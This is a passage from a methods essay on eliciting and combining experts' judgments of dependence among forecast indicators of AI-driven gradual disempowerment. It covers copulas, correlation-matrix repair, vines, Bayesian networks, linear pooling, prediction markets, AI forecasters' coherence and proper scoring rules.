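Clemen and Reilly built their method on the normal copula, which needs only one correlation per pair, a serious advantage when experts' answers are so noisy. With a correlation of 0.5 and thresholds at the top 10%, replacing the normal copula with a Gumbel raises the chance that both indicators exceed their thresholds from 3.2% to 4.6%. Raising the normal copula's correlation to 0.7 has the same effect, and experts make errors of that size even about familiar quantities. Improving the correlation estimate is therefore usually more useful than refining the copula's shape.

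This reverses for rarer events. With thresholds at the top 1%, the chance that both indicators pass them is 0.13% under the normal copula with a correlation of 0.5, 0.27% with a correlation of 0.7, and 0.42% under the Gumbel. Torre and colleagues simulated trusses under loads that were not linked by a normal copula, and found that assuming one gave wrong probabilities of collapse. They could infer a better copula from observed loads, but someone forecasting AI's effects lacks comparable data.

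Aspinall objects that copulas without tail dependence are "not conservative", and mentions the charge that they encouraged excessive risk-taking on Wall Street. Arbenz and Canestraro similarly allow an insurer to start from a prior deliberately tilted toward strong dependence. This caution makes sense for a firm deciding how much money to hold in reserve, since too little may ruin it. But it's a poor reason to choose a copula or prior when the goal is to estimate the probability of gradual disempowerment, because the estimate will be too high and readers who don't know about the tilt will take it at face value.

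The better argument for a heavier tail is feedback between the economy and the state. But feedback that operates at every level mostly shows up as a higher correlation, which the normal copula can represent. Tail dependence requires the link between the two to stay as strong or get stronger as losses become more severe. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect this, which is that people who have already lost influence are less able to correct the next loss. Critics who expect a backlash think severe losses will finally provoke resistance, so they should prefer a copula in which the link weakens in the upper tail. Choosing a copula therefore means taking a side in this disagreement, and the choice shouldn't be left to software defaults.

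Feedback isn't necessary for strong tail dependence either. The expert at the start of this section believed in it only because she saw a small chance of one overwhelming shared cause. If the AI-progress scenarios already include that cause, the analyst should ask about the tail within each scenario to avoid counting the same belief twice.

The argument is also weaker for AI-assisted hours. That indicator can't exceed 100%, and the top 10% of the expert's forecast starts at 90% of hours. Knowing whether the figure ends at 95% or 98% would barely help predict wages, so its link with them may well weaken near 100%. Wholesale replacement of workers could even lower the indicator just when income is most extreme. A tail question is most worthwhile for the pair of income and public decisions.

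An expert can help answer that question because she may know which causes could produce an extreme, whether they would reach both indicators, and which laws or physical limits would stop them. But she can't know that the tail coefficient is 0.41 rather than 0.25, since even her 95% quantiles are guesses about events she has never seen. So it seems reasonable to use the normal copula for most pairs, ask experts for causes and one or two tail probabilities where joint extremes matter most, and run the calculation again with a Gumbel copula. For income and public decisions, the analyst would then report a 3 to 5% chance that both pass their thresholds, along with the experts' reasons for favoring one end of that range.

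## Fitting pairwise answers into one joint distribution

An expert's correlations can each be plausible but impossible in combination. Suppose an expert gives AI-assisted hours a correlation of 0.8 with income not paid to workers, and also 0.8 with automated public decisions. She thinks income and decisions are barely related, so she gives that pair 0.1. No joint distribution has these three correlations, because if the first two are both 0.8, the third must be at least 0.28.

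### Where the limit comes from

On the normal scale, income and decisions each consist of a part that follows hours and a part of their own:

income = 0.8 × hours + 0.6 × *A*

decisions = 0.8 × hours + 0.6 × *B*

*A* and *B* stand for everything unrelated to hours, such as tax law or the budgets of benefit offices. (The 0.6 keeps each variance at 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.) The correlation between income and decisions is then 0.64 + 0.36 × the correlation between *A* and *B*. Even if *A* and *B* are exact opposites, that leaves 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. For any three indicators, the limits are

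*r*₁₂*r*₁₃ ± √((1 − *r*₁₂²)(1 − *r*₁₃²)).

Quadrant probabilities make the same limit easier to explain to an expert. Under a normal copula, a correlation of 0.8 means that hours and income fall on opposite sides of their medians in 20.5% of futures, and the same is true of hours and decisions. Income and decisions can be on opposite sides only if one of them is on the opposite side from hours, which happens in at most 41% of futures. They must therefore be on the same side in at least 59% of futures, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.28.

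Analysts write the correlations in a square table, the correlation matrix, and check that it is positive definite, which means that every weighted sum of the indicators has a variance above zero. The expert's answers fail this check because they imply a variance of -0.36 for the sum income + decisions − 1.6 × hours. A variance is an average of squares, so it can't be negative.

With four or more indicators, checking every group of three is not enough. Suppose hours have a correlation of 0.6 with each of three indicators that are unrelated to one another. Any three of the four are compatible, but together the three would explain 3 × 0.36 = 108% of the variance in hours. Software therefore has to test the whole matrix, and it should do so after converting the answers to the normal scale, where the limits can be slightly tighter. For example, two Spearman correlations of 0.8 require a third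 of at least 0.31 under a normal copula.

### Repairing the matrix

The quickest remedy is to have software find the nearest valid correlation matrix, usually the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. For the expert above, it replaces 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 with 0.75, 0.75 and 0.13. These changes are much smaller than the error of about 0.25 that people make when judging familiar quantities, so the repair looks harmless.

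But the nearest matrix lies on the edge of what is possible, so here anyone who knew income and decisions could calculate hours without error, which no expert believes. The analyst can avoid the edge by shrinking every correlation by 10% instead, which gives 0.72, 0.72 and 0.09.

A more serious problem is that repair spreads the correction over all three answers when the mistake may be in one. The expert may have reached 0.1 by imagining AI use as fixed and considering what else connects wages with benefit offices. Then 0.1 is her correlation between *A* and *B*, and the correlation between income and decisions should be 0.64 + 0.036, or about 0.68, but the repaired matrix gives 0.13. Werner and colleagues note that confidence in an adjusted result depends on whether the expert agrees with the adjustment. It seems reasonable to repair small conflicts that come from rounding, and to ask the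 expert to revisit larger ones.

### Showing the limits during the interview

The facilitator can also catch the conflict as it arises by showing experts which values their earlier answers still allow. *Matlatzinca* (Rongen and Morales-Nápoles, 2024) describes free software for this. Experts draw their indicators as points, connect them with arrows and enter a correlation for each arrow. The program updates the permitted range as they go, and it can plot what a correlation implies for the chance that one quantity is high when another is. Seven experts used it to judge the correlations between extreme flows in the tributaries of the river Meuse.

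The drawback of limits is that when answers conflict, the expert has to change whichever one she gives last. If our expert had started with 0.8 for hours and income and 0.1 for income and decisions, the program would have allowed only -0.52 to 0.68 for hours and decisions, so she couldn't have given her second 0.8. Organizers should therefore start with the pairs she knows best. They should also let her answer before they show the range, since seeing it first can lead her to pick the middle. Werner and colleagues warn that fixing limits in advance can make the questions much less intuitive.

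### A vine for three indicators

A third remedy is to ask for numbers that can't conflict. A vine is a way of building a joint distribution from pairs of indicators, some of them judged with other indicators already known. For the three AI indicators, the expert gives:

1. the correlation between hours and income;
2. the correlation between hours and decisions;
3. the correlation between income and decisions once hours are known.

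The third number is a conditional correlation, the correlation between *A* and *B* above. Each of the three can be anything between -1 and 1, whatever the others are. If the first two are both 0.8, the overall correlation between income and decisions is 0.46 when the conditional correlation is -0.5, 0.64 when it is zero, and 0.82 when it is 0.5.

An expert can give the conditional correlation as a quadrant probability: "Suppose AI assists exactly 55% of work hours, your median. What is the chance that income and decisions end on the same side of their medians?" An answer of 50% means that only AI use connects income and decisions. An answer of 40% means a conditional correlation of -0.31, and the overall correlation is still 0.53.

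An expert who prefers conditional medians can give those instead. *Prior Elicitation for Generalised Linear Models and Extensions* (2023) works through the vine one level at a time and requires that new information never make the expert less certain.

With *n* indicators, a vine has *n* − 1 levels, called trees, and the links in one tree become the points that the next tree connects. Morales Nápoles (2009), in *Bayesian Belief Nets and Vines in Aviation Safety and other Applications*, remarks that seven quantities can form about as many different vines as the Milky Way has stars. Under a normal copula, the choice of vine affects only which questions the expert has to answer.

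The choice of which pairs to link first matters more when the links have different copulas. Being able to mix copulas is the main appeal of vines for statisticians with plenty of data. *Vine Copulas for Analyzing Multivariate Conditional Dependencies in Electronic Health Records Data* (2026) lists tail dependence as one of the things vines can capture. An analyst who wants a Gumbel copula for income and decisions should link them in the first tree. In the vine above, that copula would describe only how their extremes move together once hours are known.

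Most vines also assume that a conditional correlation is the same at every value of the conditioning variable. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) calls this the simplifying assumption and criticizes the literature for systematically ignoring how the correlation can change with that variable. The assumption is doubtful for gradual disempowerment, because lost wages may weaken people's influence over the state only where AI can replace officials. The facilitator can test it by asking the conditional question again with AI assisting 90% of work hours. She should first ask for the expert's new medians for income and decisions, since both will have changed.

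### Larger networks and long conditions

A vine for ten indicators needs 45 correlations, the last of which is conditional on eight other indicators. A non-parametric Bayesian network needs fewer, because each arrow left out of the diagram sets a conditional correlation to zero. "Non-parametric" means the marginal forecasts can have any shape. The first arrow into an indicator represents an ordinary rank correlation, and each later arrow represents a rank correlation conditional on the causes before it.

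In *Eliciting conditional and unconditional rank correlations from conditional probabilities* (2008), Morales, Kurowicka and Roelen tried this on missed approaches, in which a crew breaks off an unsafe landing and tries again. One airline pilot, also a researcher, answered seven questions in two and a half hours. He first forecast the number of missed approaches per 100,000 flights at Schiphol airport. He then gave the chance that this number would be above its median among flights with an unusually large distance to the aircraft ahead. Each further question added a condition to the earlier ones.

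| Condition added (above its median) | His answer | Range left open | Conditional rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the aircraft ahead | 15% | 0 to 100% | -0.88 |
| Crosswind | 18% | 0 to 30% | 0.20 |
| Deviation from target speed | 20% | 1 to 35% | 0.12 |
| Crew sleepiness | 24% | 2 to 38% | 0.23 |
| Visibility | 22% | 4 to 45% | -0.11 |
| Fuel on board | 24% | 3 to 40% | 0.11 |

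The method took far less work than a conventional network that divided the same quantities into categories, which would have needed over 1.2 million probabilities. But the last five answers all lie between 18% and 24%, so each of those correlations depends on a difference of a few percentage points. By the last question, the pilot had to imagine flights that were above the median on six quantities at once.

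Dutch researchers later built a network for air-transport safety with about 1,500 quantities and more than 4,000 arrows. Experts supplied correlations for the parts about flight crews and air traffic controllers. Morales Nápoles reports that experts tended to object to questions with many conditions. For the controllers, the researchers therefore asked an exceedance question about only one cause, then asked how strong the other correlations were relative to the correlation for that cause.

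Morales-Nápoles, Delgado-Hernández and colleagues (2013), in *A continuous Bayesian network for earth dams' risk assessment*, used such ratio questions for seven dams in the State of Mexico. Four experts each quantified 16 links among ten variables. One expert gave a 30% chance that a dam's safety factor is above its median if the interval between major maintenance is longer than his median of 30 years. This answer corresponds to a rank correlation of -0.57. He put the correlation for rainfall at 0.25 times that value, or -0.14, and the correlation for earthquakes at 1.2 times that value, or -0.68.

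Experts can give these answers quickly without realizing how much they imply. The last answer corresponds to a conditional correlation of -0.87. On the normal scale, the three causes together explain 86% of the variance in the safety factor, which leaves little for design, soil or workmanship. The facilitator could have told the expert that percentage and asked whether he believed it.

The possible values of a ratio also depend on the rest of the diagram. In an example from Morales Nápoles, an expert says that a second correlation is -1.68 times the first, which is possible if the two causes are unrelated. Data later show a correlation of 0.1 between the causes. The ratio must then lie between -1.59 and 1.83, so the expert has to revise it. If the expert had given a conditional correlation instead, it would still be possible, though the overall correlation it implies would change.

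Morales Nápoles thinks, from experience with these projects, that experts find ratios easier than questions with long lists of conditions. Werner and colleagues report that comparisons of accuracy favor neither format. *Elicitation of Rank Correlations with Probabilities of Concordance*, which concerns a network for the condition of ventilation equipment in buildings, also finds no consensus on the best way to ask. For AI indicators, stopping at two conditions seems sensible. If a third cause matters, the expert can give its correlation with the indicator alone, and the software can check that the result is possible.

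### From three answers to a scenario

Suppose an expert gives these quadrant probabilities for the three AI indicators.

| Pair | Same side of their medians | Normal-copula correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Hours and income | 70% | 0.59 |
| Hours and decisions | 75% | 0.71 |
| Income and decisions | 60% | 0.31 |

The first two answers allow anything from 45% to 95% for the third, so her 60% is compatible with them. Together, the three answers imply a conditional correlation of -0.19 between income and decisions. This means that if AI use is at its median, she should expect the other two to agree only 44% of the time. She may believe this, perhaps because she thinks voters who lose pay insist on human officials. Or she may not have meant it, since a third answer of 64% would have implied no remaining link between income and decisions.

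An exceedance question could easily hide this. Her answers imply a 75% chance that decisions are high if hours are high, and the same 75% if hours and income are both high. If income had no further link to decisions, the second figure would be 78%, because high income suggests that hours are well above their median. An unchanged answer means "no further link" only when the conditions are unrelated to each other, as the pilot's conditions were in the diagram.

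The chance that all three indicators end on the same side of their medians takes one line of arithmetic. In any future, either all three are on the same side and all three pairs agree, or one indicator is on its own and exactly one pair agrees. If the first case has probability *S*, the expected number of agreeing pairs is 3*S* + (1 − *S*), or 1 + 2*S*. That number is also the sum of the quadrant probabilities, so

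*S* = (0.70 + 0.75 + 0.60 − 1)/2 = 52.5%.

This holds for any copula. If the joint distribution is symmetric, as it is under a normal copula, half of the 52.5% is on the adverse side. The expert therefore gives a 26% chance that all three indicators will be worse than her medians, compared with 12.5% if they were independent. Without symmetry, the figure could be from 22.5% to 30%. It can't exceed 30% because income and decisions are both high in only 30% of futures. They are also both low in only 30%, which leaves at least 22.5% of the 52.5% on the adverse side.

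### Extreme thresholds

An outcome with all three indicators above their medians is still far from disempowerment. It would be more worrying if all three passed their adverse thresholds, which each indicator has a 10% chance of doing.

The counting argument still works here, but it gives only the combined probability that all three pass or none does. At the medians, symmetry splits that total in half. At the 10% thresholds, the total is 81%, nearly all of it from futures in which none passes, and the expert's answers don't determine the exact split. Her quadrant probabilities don't determine the total either, because it also depends on the copula.

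The analyst therefore chooses a copula and simulates. With a normal copula, each simulated future starts from three independent standard normal numbers, *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃:

- hours = *e*₁
- income = 0.59*e*₁ + 0.81*e*₂
- decisions = 0.71*e*₁ − 0.13*e*₂ + 0.69*e*₃

These weights reproduce her three correlations. The analyst turns each result into a percentile and reads the value at that percentile from her marginal forecast. For example, if the three numbers are 1.0, -0.5 and 0.8, hours are at their 84th percentile, income at its 57th and decisions at their 91st. In that future, AI assists about 83% of work hours, half of all income does not go to workers, and software makes slightly more than half of public-service decisions.

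| Thresholds passed | If independent | Her answers, normal copula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 79.0% |
| One | 24.3% | 13.7% |
| Two | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| All three | 0.1% | 1.7% |

Rare scenarios need many simulated futures. In 1,000, about 17 would pass all three thresholds, give or take 4, so two runs could easily differ by half. In 100,000, the count is about 1,700, give or take 40, and the choice of copula then causes much more error than the simulation. Her answer about income and decisions also matters, since changing it from 60% to 64% raises the probability of passing all three thresholds from 1.7% to 2.0%.

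The simulated futures are also the best material for describing scenarios. Of the 5.6% in which two thresholds are passed, more than half have heavy AI use and automated public services while workers keep their share of income. The combination in which income and decisions pass their thresholds but hours don't has only a 0.5% chance. A policymaker might want to prepare separately for the first combination.

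The analyst should check the indicators' values in the simulated futures where all three thresholds are passed. Hours are typically at about their 98th percentile in these futures, so a scenario that placed every indicator exactly at its threshold would be too mild. Two or three of these futures, printed with all their values, illustrate the group better than its medians do.

Readers may also ask what to expect if one indicator takes a certain value. To answer, the analyst fixes that indicator and draws only the others. *Sampling from Conditional Distributions of Simplified Vines* (2025) covers this for vines that mix several kinds of copula. For a normal copula, the formulas above are enough, with *e*₁ held constant. If AI assists exactly 90% of work hours, the expert's answers imply a 26% chance that income passes its threshold, a 30% chance that decisions do, and a 5.6% chance that both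 do.

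## Combining experts and checking their answers

Two economists forecast the share of work hours assisted by AI and the labor share of income for 2050. The first expects 30% of hours and a labor share of 52%, while the second expects 60% and 44%. Both have standard deviations of 10 points for hours and 4 points for the labor share, and consider the two indicators independent.

An organizer who averages the two forecasts for hours, then separately averages the two for the labor share, loses the fact that the same economist gave the high figure for hours and the low one for the labor share. Averaging the two economists' joint distributions keeps that information. This method is called a linear pool, and with equal weights it is equivalent to tossing a coin to choose one economist, then drawing both indicators from that economist's joint distribution.

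The pool's covariance follows from the law of total covariance, with experts in place of scenarios. Neither economist sees any dependence, so the covariance within experts is zero. Each economist's means are 15 points from the average for hours and 4 points from the average for the labor share, in opposite directions, so the covariance between experts is ½ × (-15 × 4) + ½ × (15 × -4) = -60. Disagreement also raises the variances, to 100 + 225 = 325 for hours and 16 + 16 = 32 for the labor share. The correlation between hours and the labor share is therefore -60/√(325 × 32), or -0.59, and the correlation between hours and the share of income not paid to workers is 0.59.

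The pool gives a 12.5% chance that AI assists more than 60% of hours and the labor share is below 44%, both at once. Averaging the experts' forecasts for each event separately and then multiplying the two averages gives 6.6%.

### Should disagreement count as dependence?

An observer who can't tell which economist is right has good reason to believe in a correlation of -0.59, even though no one on the panel does. Suppose the observer learns that AI assisted 60% of hours. The second economist expected that figure, and it is three standard deviations above the first economist's forecast, so the odds are now 90 to 1 in favor of the second. The observer's expected labor share falls from 48% to 44.1%, although neither economist would have changed their own forecast of it.

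This reasoning assumes that whoever was right about hours is also right about pay. That is plausible if the economists disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. It is much less plausible if the second economist expects low pay because of court rulings against unions, or was using the Commerce Department's lower measure of the labor share. In the last case, a misunderstanding about definitions would appear in the results as a link between AI and wages.

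If *q* is the chance that the same economist is right about both indicators, the pooled correlation is (2*q* − 1) × -0.59. This gives -0.29 when *q* is 75% and zero when *q* is 50%. Using a linear pool means assuming that *q* is 100% without eliciting it.

Small panels have the same problem as small sets of scenarios. If a panel has only two experts and their means differ on both indicators, the correlation between those means is always 1 or -1. With ten experts whose means are unrelated, the correlation will typically be about 0.3 away from zero by chance.

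Organizers can ask the first economist, "Suppose AI assists 60% of hours, as your colleague expects. What labor share would you then expect?" If he says 47%, he does think the indicators are related, but had only been considering futures close to his own forecast. His revised answers now include the dependence. If he stays at 52%, the two economists do disagree about pay. Either way, it seems best to publish both the average correlation within experts and the correlation of the pool, since a reader who sees only -0.59 will assume that at least one expert believes the correlation is that strong.

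### Averaging correlations or distributions

Suppose two experts agree on every marginal forecast, but one gives each pair of indicators a correlation of 0.2 and the other gives 0.8, both on the normal scale. The analyst can average the correlations to 0.5, which gives a 1.6% chance that all three indicators pass their 10% thresholds. Or the analyst can pool the distributions, which averages the experts' own chances of 0.4% and 4.1% to give 2.2%.

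The pooled figure is higher because the joint chance rises faster and faster as the correlation increases. It is also easier to explain, since the pool's probability for any event is the average of the experts' probabilities. But one expert can dominate that average when the event is rare. If a third expert gives 1.6%, the pooled figure is 2.0%, but it falls to 1.0% without the expert who gave 4.1%. Publishing each expert's figure next to the pooled one lets readers see how much one expert affects it.

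Morales-Nápoles and colleagues note that a weighted average of valid correlation matrices is itself valid, so the analyst never has to repair it. They add that averaging may create links that are missing from the experts' diagrams. For example, one expert thinks hours affect income and income affects decisions, each with a correlation of 0.8, which gives 0.64 between hours and decisions. Another thinks all three are unrelated. The averages are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.32. A chain with links of 0.4 would give only 0.16 between hours and decisions, so the average implies a direct link that neither expert drew.

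In *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, Robert Winkler and Robert Clemen averaged correlation judgments across people and across question formats. Both kinds of averaging improved accuracy, with diminishing returns, but adding people generally helped much more than adding formats. Accuracy improved most when they kept only the people who did particularly well individually.

Averaging experts' answers helps less when they share errors. In Clemen and Reilly's stock-return pilot, averaging the 58 students' direct answers cut the error from 0.24 to 0.11, but it would have fallen to about 0.03 if their errors had been independent. AI experts probably share more of their errors than those students did, so a tenth expert from another field may help more than a tenth AI researcher.

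### Letting experts talk

Discussion among experts can fix problems that mathematically combining their answers can't. In ten minutes of conversation, two economists would discover that they are using different measures of the labor share, or that one of them has never considered what replacing caseworkers would legally require.

Group discussion can also hide disagreement. Dependence judgments rest on stories about causes, and a confident speaker with a good one may persuade the whole panel to give a correlation of 0.8. Ten experts then appear to agree, but their answers are closer to one independent judgment than to ten. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) tries to keep the benefits of discussion while avoiding this problem. Experts answer privately, discuss their reasons, and answer privately again, and the analyst combines their final answers. SHELF's workshops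 end instead with a distribution that the group agrees on. For dependence, the IDEA ending seems preferable because the spread of the final answers is useful. Readers should know if one expert still answers 0.2 and another 0.8 after discussion.

### Weighting experts by their record

The Classical Model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, is a common way to give better experts more weight. Organizers add seed questions whose answers they already know or will soon learn. Experts usually give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values fall below her lowest quantile, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above her highest. Her calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss these percentages by at least as much as she did. Her weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow her forecasts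 are, and experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.

The score treats seed questions as independent, which is a serious problem for AI. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that seed questions often share a driver, as when they cover the same quantity in several regions. If that driver surprises everyone, a perfectly calibrated expert misses many of them at once. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%.

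Suppose an expert answers 20 seeds about AI adoption in different states, and adoption turns out unexpectedly fast everywhere. None of the true values fall in her lowest range, 4 fall in the second, 12 in the third and 4 in the highest. Her score is 0.009. If the 20 seeds carry only as much information as 12 independent ones, her score rises to 0.075 and her weight increases eightfold. The figure of 12 is realistic. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 seeds in three social science studies were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones, though these estimates depend on how one models the shared driver.

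Adding more seeds doesn't solve this. Calleo shows that if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25 after accounting for the expert's knowledge, the seeds are worth at most about 15 independent ones, however many there are. It is better to choose seeds from different fields, such as tax law, benefit administration and software use.

### A score for dependence

All of this measures skill with single quantities. To measure skill with dependence, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues propose seeds whose correlations the organizers know. They compare an expert's correlation matrix *A* with the true matrix *B* using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two that have nothing in common. The dependence calibration score is 1 minus this distance. Under a normal copula it is

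score = 1 − √(1 − η), where η = (det *A* × det *B*)^¼ / √det((*A* + *B*)/2).

The determinant, det, is a single number that falls from 1 to 0 as the overall dependence gets stronger. For two indicators it is 1 − *r*². If the true correlation is 0.6, the scores are:

| Expert's correlation | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.75 |
| -0.6 | 0.55 |

An expert who overstates the link by 0.3 scores worse than one who sees no link, and an expert who gets the direction wrong still scores 0.55. Organizers should therefore compare each score with the score for answering zero to every question.

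Comparing only the determinants would be simpler but can miss large errors. In *Measuring Experts' performance in assessing dependence*, Morales Nápoles gives an example in which an expert reverses the sign of one conditional correlation. This lowers the implied correlation between two of the quantities from 0.80 to 0.14 but doesn't change the determinant.

Morales-Nápoles and colleagues tried the score in their Alabama study, where the best judge of single quantities in one group was among the worst on dependence. The Classical Model would have given that person all of the group's weight. In the other group, it would have given 93% of the weight to someone who ranked fifth of seven on dependence for one data set and sixth for the other. Calculated from the published figures, the rank correlation between experts' Classical Model performance and their dependence scores is between -0.14 and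 0.21 within each group and data set. With seven people in each group, these results can't rule out a moderate link, but they don't support using weights from single quantities to combine judgments about dependence.

Weights based on the dependence score raised the combined score from 0.66 to 0.95 in one case, from 0.37 to 0.60 and 0.52 in two others, and from 0.74 to 0.76 in the last. But the researchers chose the weights using the same matrix on which they scored the result, so the weighted combination was almost bound to score well.

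Each group judged two matrices, so the published figures allow a fairer test, which is to pick the best expert on one matrix and see how that person did on the other.

| Group | Chosen on | Scored on | Chosen expert | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Realistic data | Altered data | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| First | Altered data | Realistic data | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Second | Realistic data | Altered data | 0.49 | 0.37 |
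| Second | Altered data | Realistic data | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The chosen expert beat equal weights in three of the four cases. The rankings on the two matrices were also correlated, at about 0.4 and 0.8, so skill at judging dependence seems to carry over from one problem to another, at least when the two are this similar. This is encouraging for dependence seeds, though the evidence comes from 14 people who had the data in front of them. The score also doesn't test how well experts judge dependence in the tails, because it assumes a normal copula. Morales Nápoles lists as open questions whether experts can recognize asymmetric dependence and how to combine their answers when they disagree about it.

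### Markets for conditional bets

A combinatorial prediction market combines people's views without a panel or an analyst. Participants can bet on an event or on one event given another, and every bet adjusts a single joint distribution. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded two such markets. DAGGRE covered foreign events from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 100 questions open at a time and 300 users a month (Hanson, 2016, *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*). Its successor, SciCast, covered science and technology and had more than 10,000 users, about 800 questions and about 200 forecasts a day (Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, 2015, *SciCast*).

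Suppose the market gives a 20% chance that automated public decisions pass their threshold if income does, and a participant thinks the chance is 40%. She moves the market to 40%. Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, describe the payment rule, under which her points change by

*b* × ln(new probability / old probability)

for whatever happens. With *b* at 100, she gains 69 points if both indicators pass and loses 29 if only income does. If income doesn't pass, the bet is off. Her bet leaves the market's forecast for income unchanged, which lets a specialist in public administration bet on that link without having a view about wages.

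The market's answers are coherent because it computes all of them from one Bayesian network. But two questions with no path between them in the network count as independent, whether or not anyone has considered how they relate. SciCast's 800 questions formed about 320,000 pairs. At 200 forecasts a day, covering each pair once would have taken more than four years.

The reward for betting on rare combinations is also tiny. If our participant is right, she can expect to gain about 10 points if income passes its threshold, but the chance of that is only 10%, so her expected gain is about 1 point. For a bet about 2050, she would also have to wait more than two decades. Laskey, Hanson and colleagues found that small payments for activity produced large bursts of activity, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect.

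Prices for combined bets on commercial markets aren't a good substitute, because they can't be read as joint probabilities. On Kalshi, dealers quote a price for each combination on request. In *ParlayMarket*, Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) collected 33 quotes for pairs of basketball and tennis results, which should be nearly independent. All 33 were above the product of the two separate prices, and 13 were above the price of the less likely result, which breaks the upper Fréchet bound. The quotes include a markup, so they don't show that the dealers were confused about probability.

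### Asking AI systems

AI forecasters could answer hundreds of dependence questions without getting tired. On single questions, the best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best human ones. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from another benchmark.

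Forecasts of separate events can each be good and still be inconsistent with one another. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested this with 15 language models. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, and it exists only if the probabilities are incoherent. For example, an expert might give income a 10% chance of passing its threshold, but give income and decisions a 12% chance of both passing theirs. At her odds, someone could buy a bet from her for 5 cents that pays 50 cents if income passes, and sell her one for 6 cents that pays 50 cents if both pass. They would be sure of at least one cent of profit. That one cent corresponds to the smallest change that would make her answers coherent, which is to move each by one percentage point, to 11%.

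The researchers asked the models for the chances that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges. The average guaranteed profit ran from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, to 20 cents for the least coherent. Accuracy differed far less between models, though the more coherent ones were generally more accurate.

The follow-up experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, so newer models may behave differently. Adding joint questions about two stocks made the model's answers less coherent, even though it saw the return history of both. Richer logical links between the questions also made the answers less coherent when the number of questions stayed fixed. Irrelevant remarks, such as one about a phone battery being at 70%, could make them much less coherent. Repeating each question and averaging the answers helped only a little,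 because 95% of the answers were identical every time. Putting all 14 questions about one stock in a single prompt removed almost all of the incoherence.

An organizer who uses AI respondents should therefore put all the questions about a group of indicators in one prompt and check the answers with the linear program that Andrews and Sarkar used. The check can be run before outcomes are known, so it works for forecasts about 2050. Andrews and Sarkar applied it to stock returns up to ten years ahead. It has to cover the whole set of answers, because answers can be coherent for every pair even if no single joint distribution fits them all (*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, 2026).

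A panel of AI respondents can also show much less disagreement than a panel of experts. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, gave GPT-4o 2,368 expert biographies and had it answer the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters. It was about as accurate as the human panel, but the biographies made no measurable difference to its accuracy. Its forecasts for inflation in the following year had a typical standard deviation of 0.04 points, compared with 0.24 among the humans. A pool of such personas would contain almost none of the disagreement that produced the -0.59 at the start of this section. An organizer who wants variety should use different models, but only good ones. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

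### Scoring forecasts after the fact

When 2050 is over, an analyst can score each expert's joint forecast against what happened. A scoring rule is proper if an expert gets her best expected score by reporting what she really believes. The energy score, which Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery proposed in 2007, is proper:

energy score = E‖*X* − *y*‖ − ½ E‖*X* − *X*′‖.

Here *y* is the outcome for all the indicators together, *X* and *X*′ are two independent draws from the expert's joint distribution, and ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance. Lower scores are better. The first term is the average distance between her simulated futures and the real one. The second term credits her for admitting uncertainty by lowering her score more when her simulated futures are further apart.

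The energy score is barely sensitive to errors in dependence. If two indicators on the normal scale have a true correlation of 0.6, an expert who has the right marginal forecasts but treats the indicators as independent has an expected score only 1.4% worse than a perfect forecaster's. Getting one median wrong by half a standard deviation makes the expected score about 7% worse.

Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill designed the variogram score in 2015 to be more sensitive to dependence. In its simplest form, it compares the gap between each pair of indicators with the gap the expert expected:

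variogram score = sum over pairs of (|*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ| − E|*X*ᵢ − *X*ⱼ|)².

The gap should be small if two indicators move together. On the normal scale, an expert who believes the correlation is 0.6 expects an average gap of 0.71, and one who believes the indicators are independent expects 1.13. This score misses other mistakes, such as a forecast that is too low by the same amount for every indicator, because the gaps stay the same. Analysts should therefore report both scores. They also need to put the indicators on a common scale first and use that scale for every expert.

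No scoring rule can make up for having only one outcome, and the United States in 2050 will supply only one gap between each pair of indicators. If the true correlation is 0.6, the variogram score favors the expert who said 0.6 over the one who said zero only 70% of the time. If the indicators are independent, it favors the expert who said zero only 51% of the time. Even a rule that uses the full probabilities would need about 13 independent joint outcomes to reach typical odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the expert who correctly said 0.6.

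Waiting for 2051 adds little information, because that year's values will be close to those of 2050. Other countries would add more, but they all face the same AI progress, so 30 countries would provide far less information than 30 independent outcomes.

### Tests that can be run now

The easiest test is to ask the question in reverse, which also works for thresholds. Suppose an expert gives income a 10% chance of passing its threshold and, this time, gives decisions only a 5% chance. She also says that if decisions pass, income has a 40% chance of passing. The chance that both pass is then 2%, so if income passes, decisions must have a 20% chance of passing. If she instead answers 40% to both questions, her answers imply two different chances that both pass, 2% and 4%, and the facilitator can ask which one she believes. The facilitator can also repeat a few of the original questions after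 a week to see how much of the panel's disagreement is noise.

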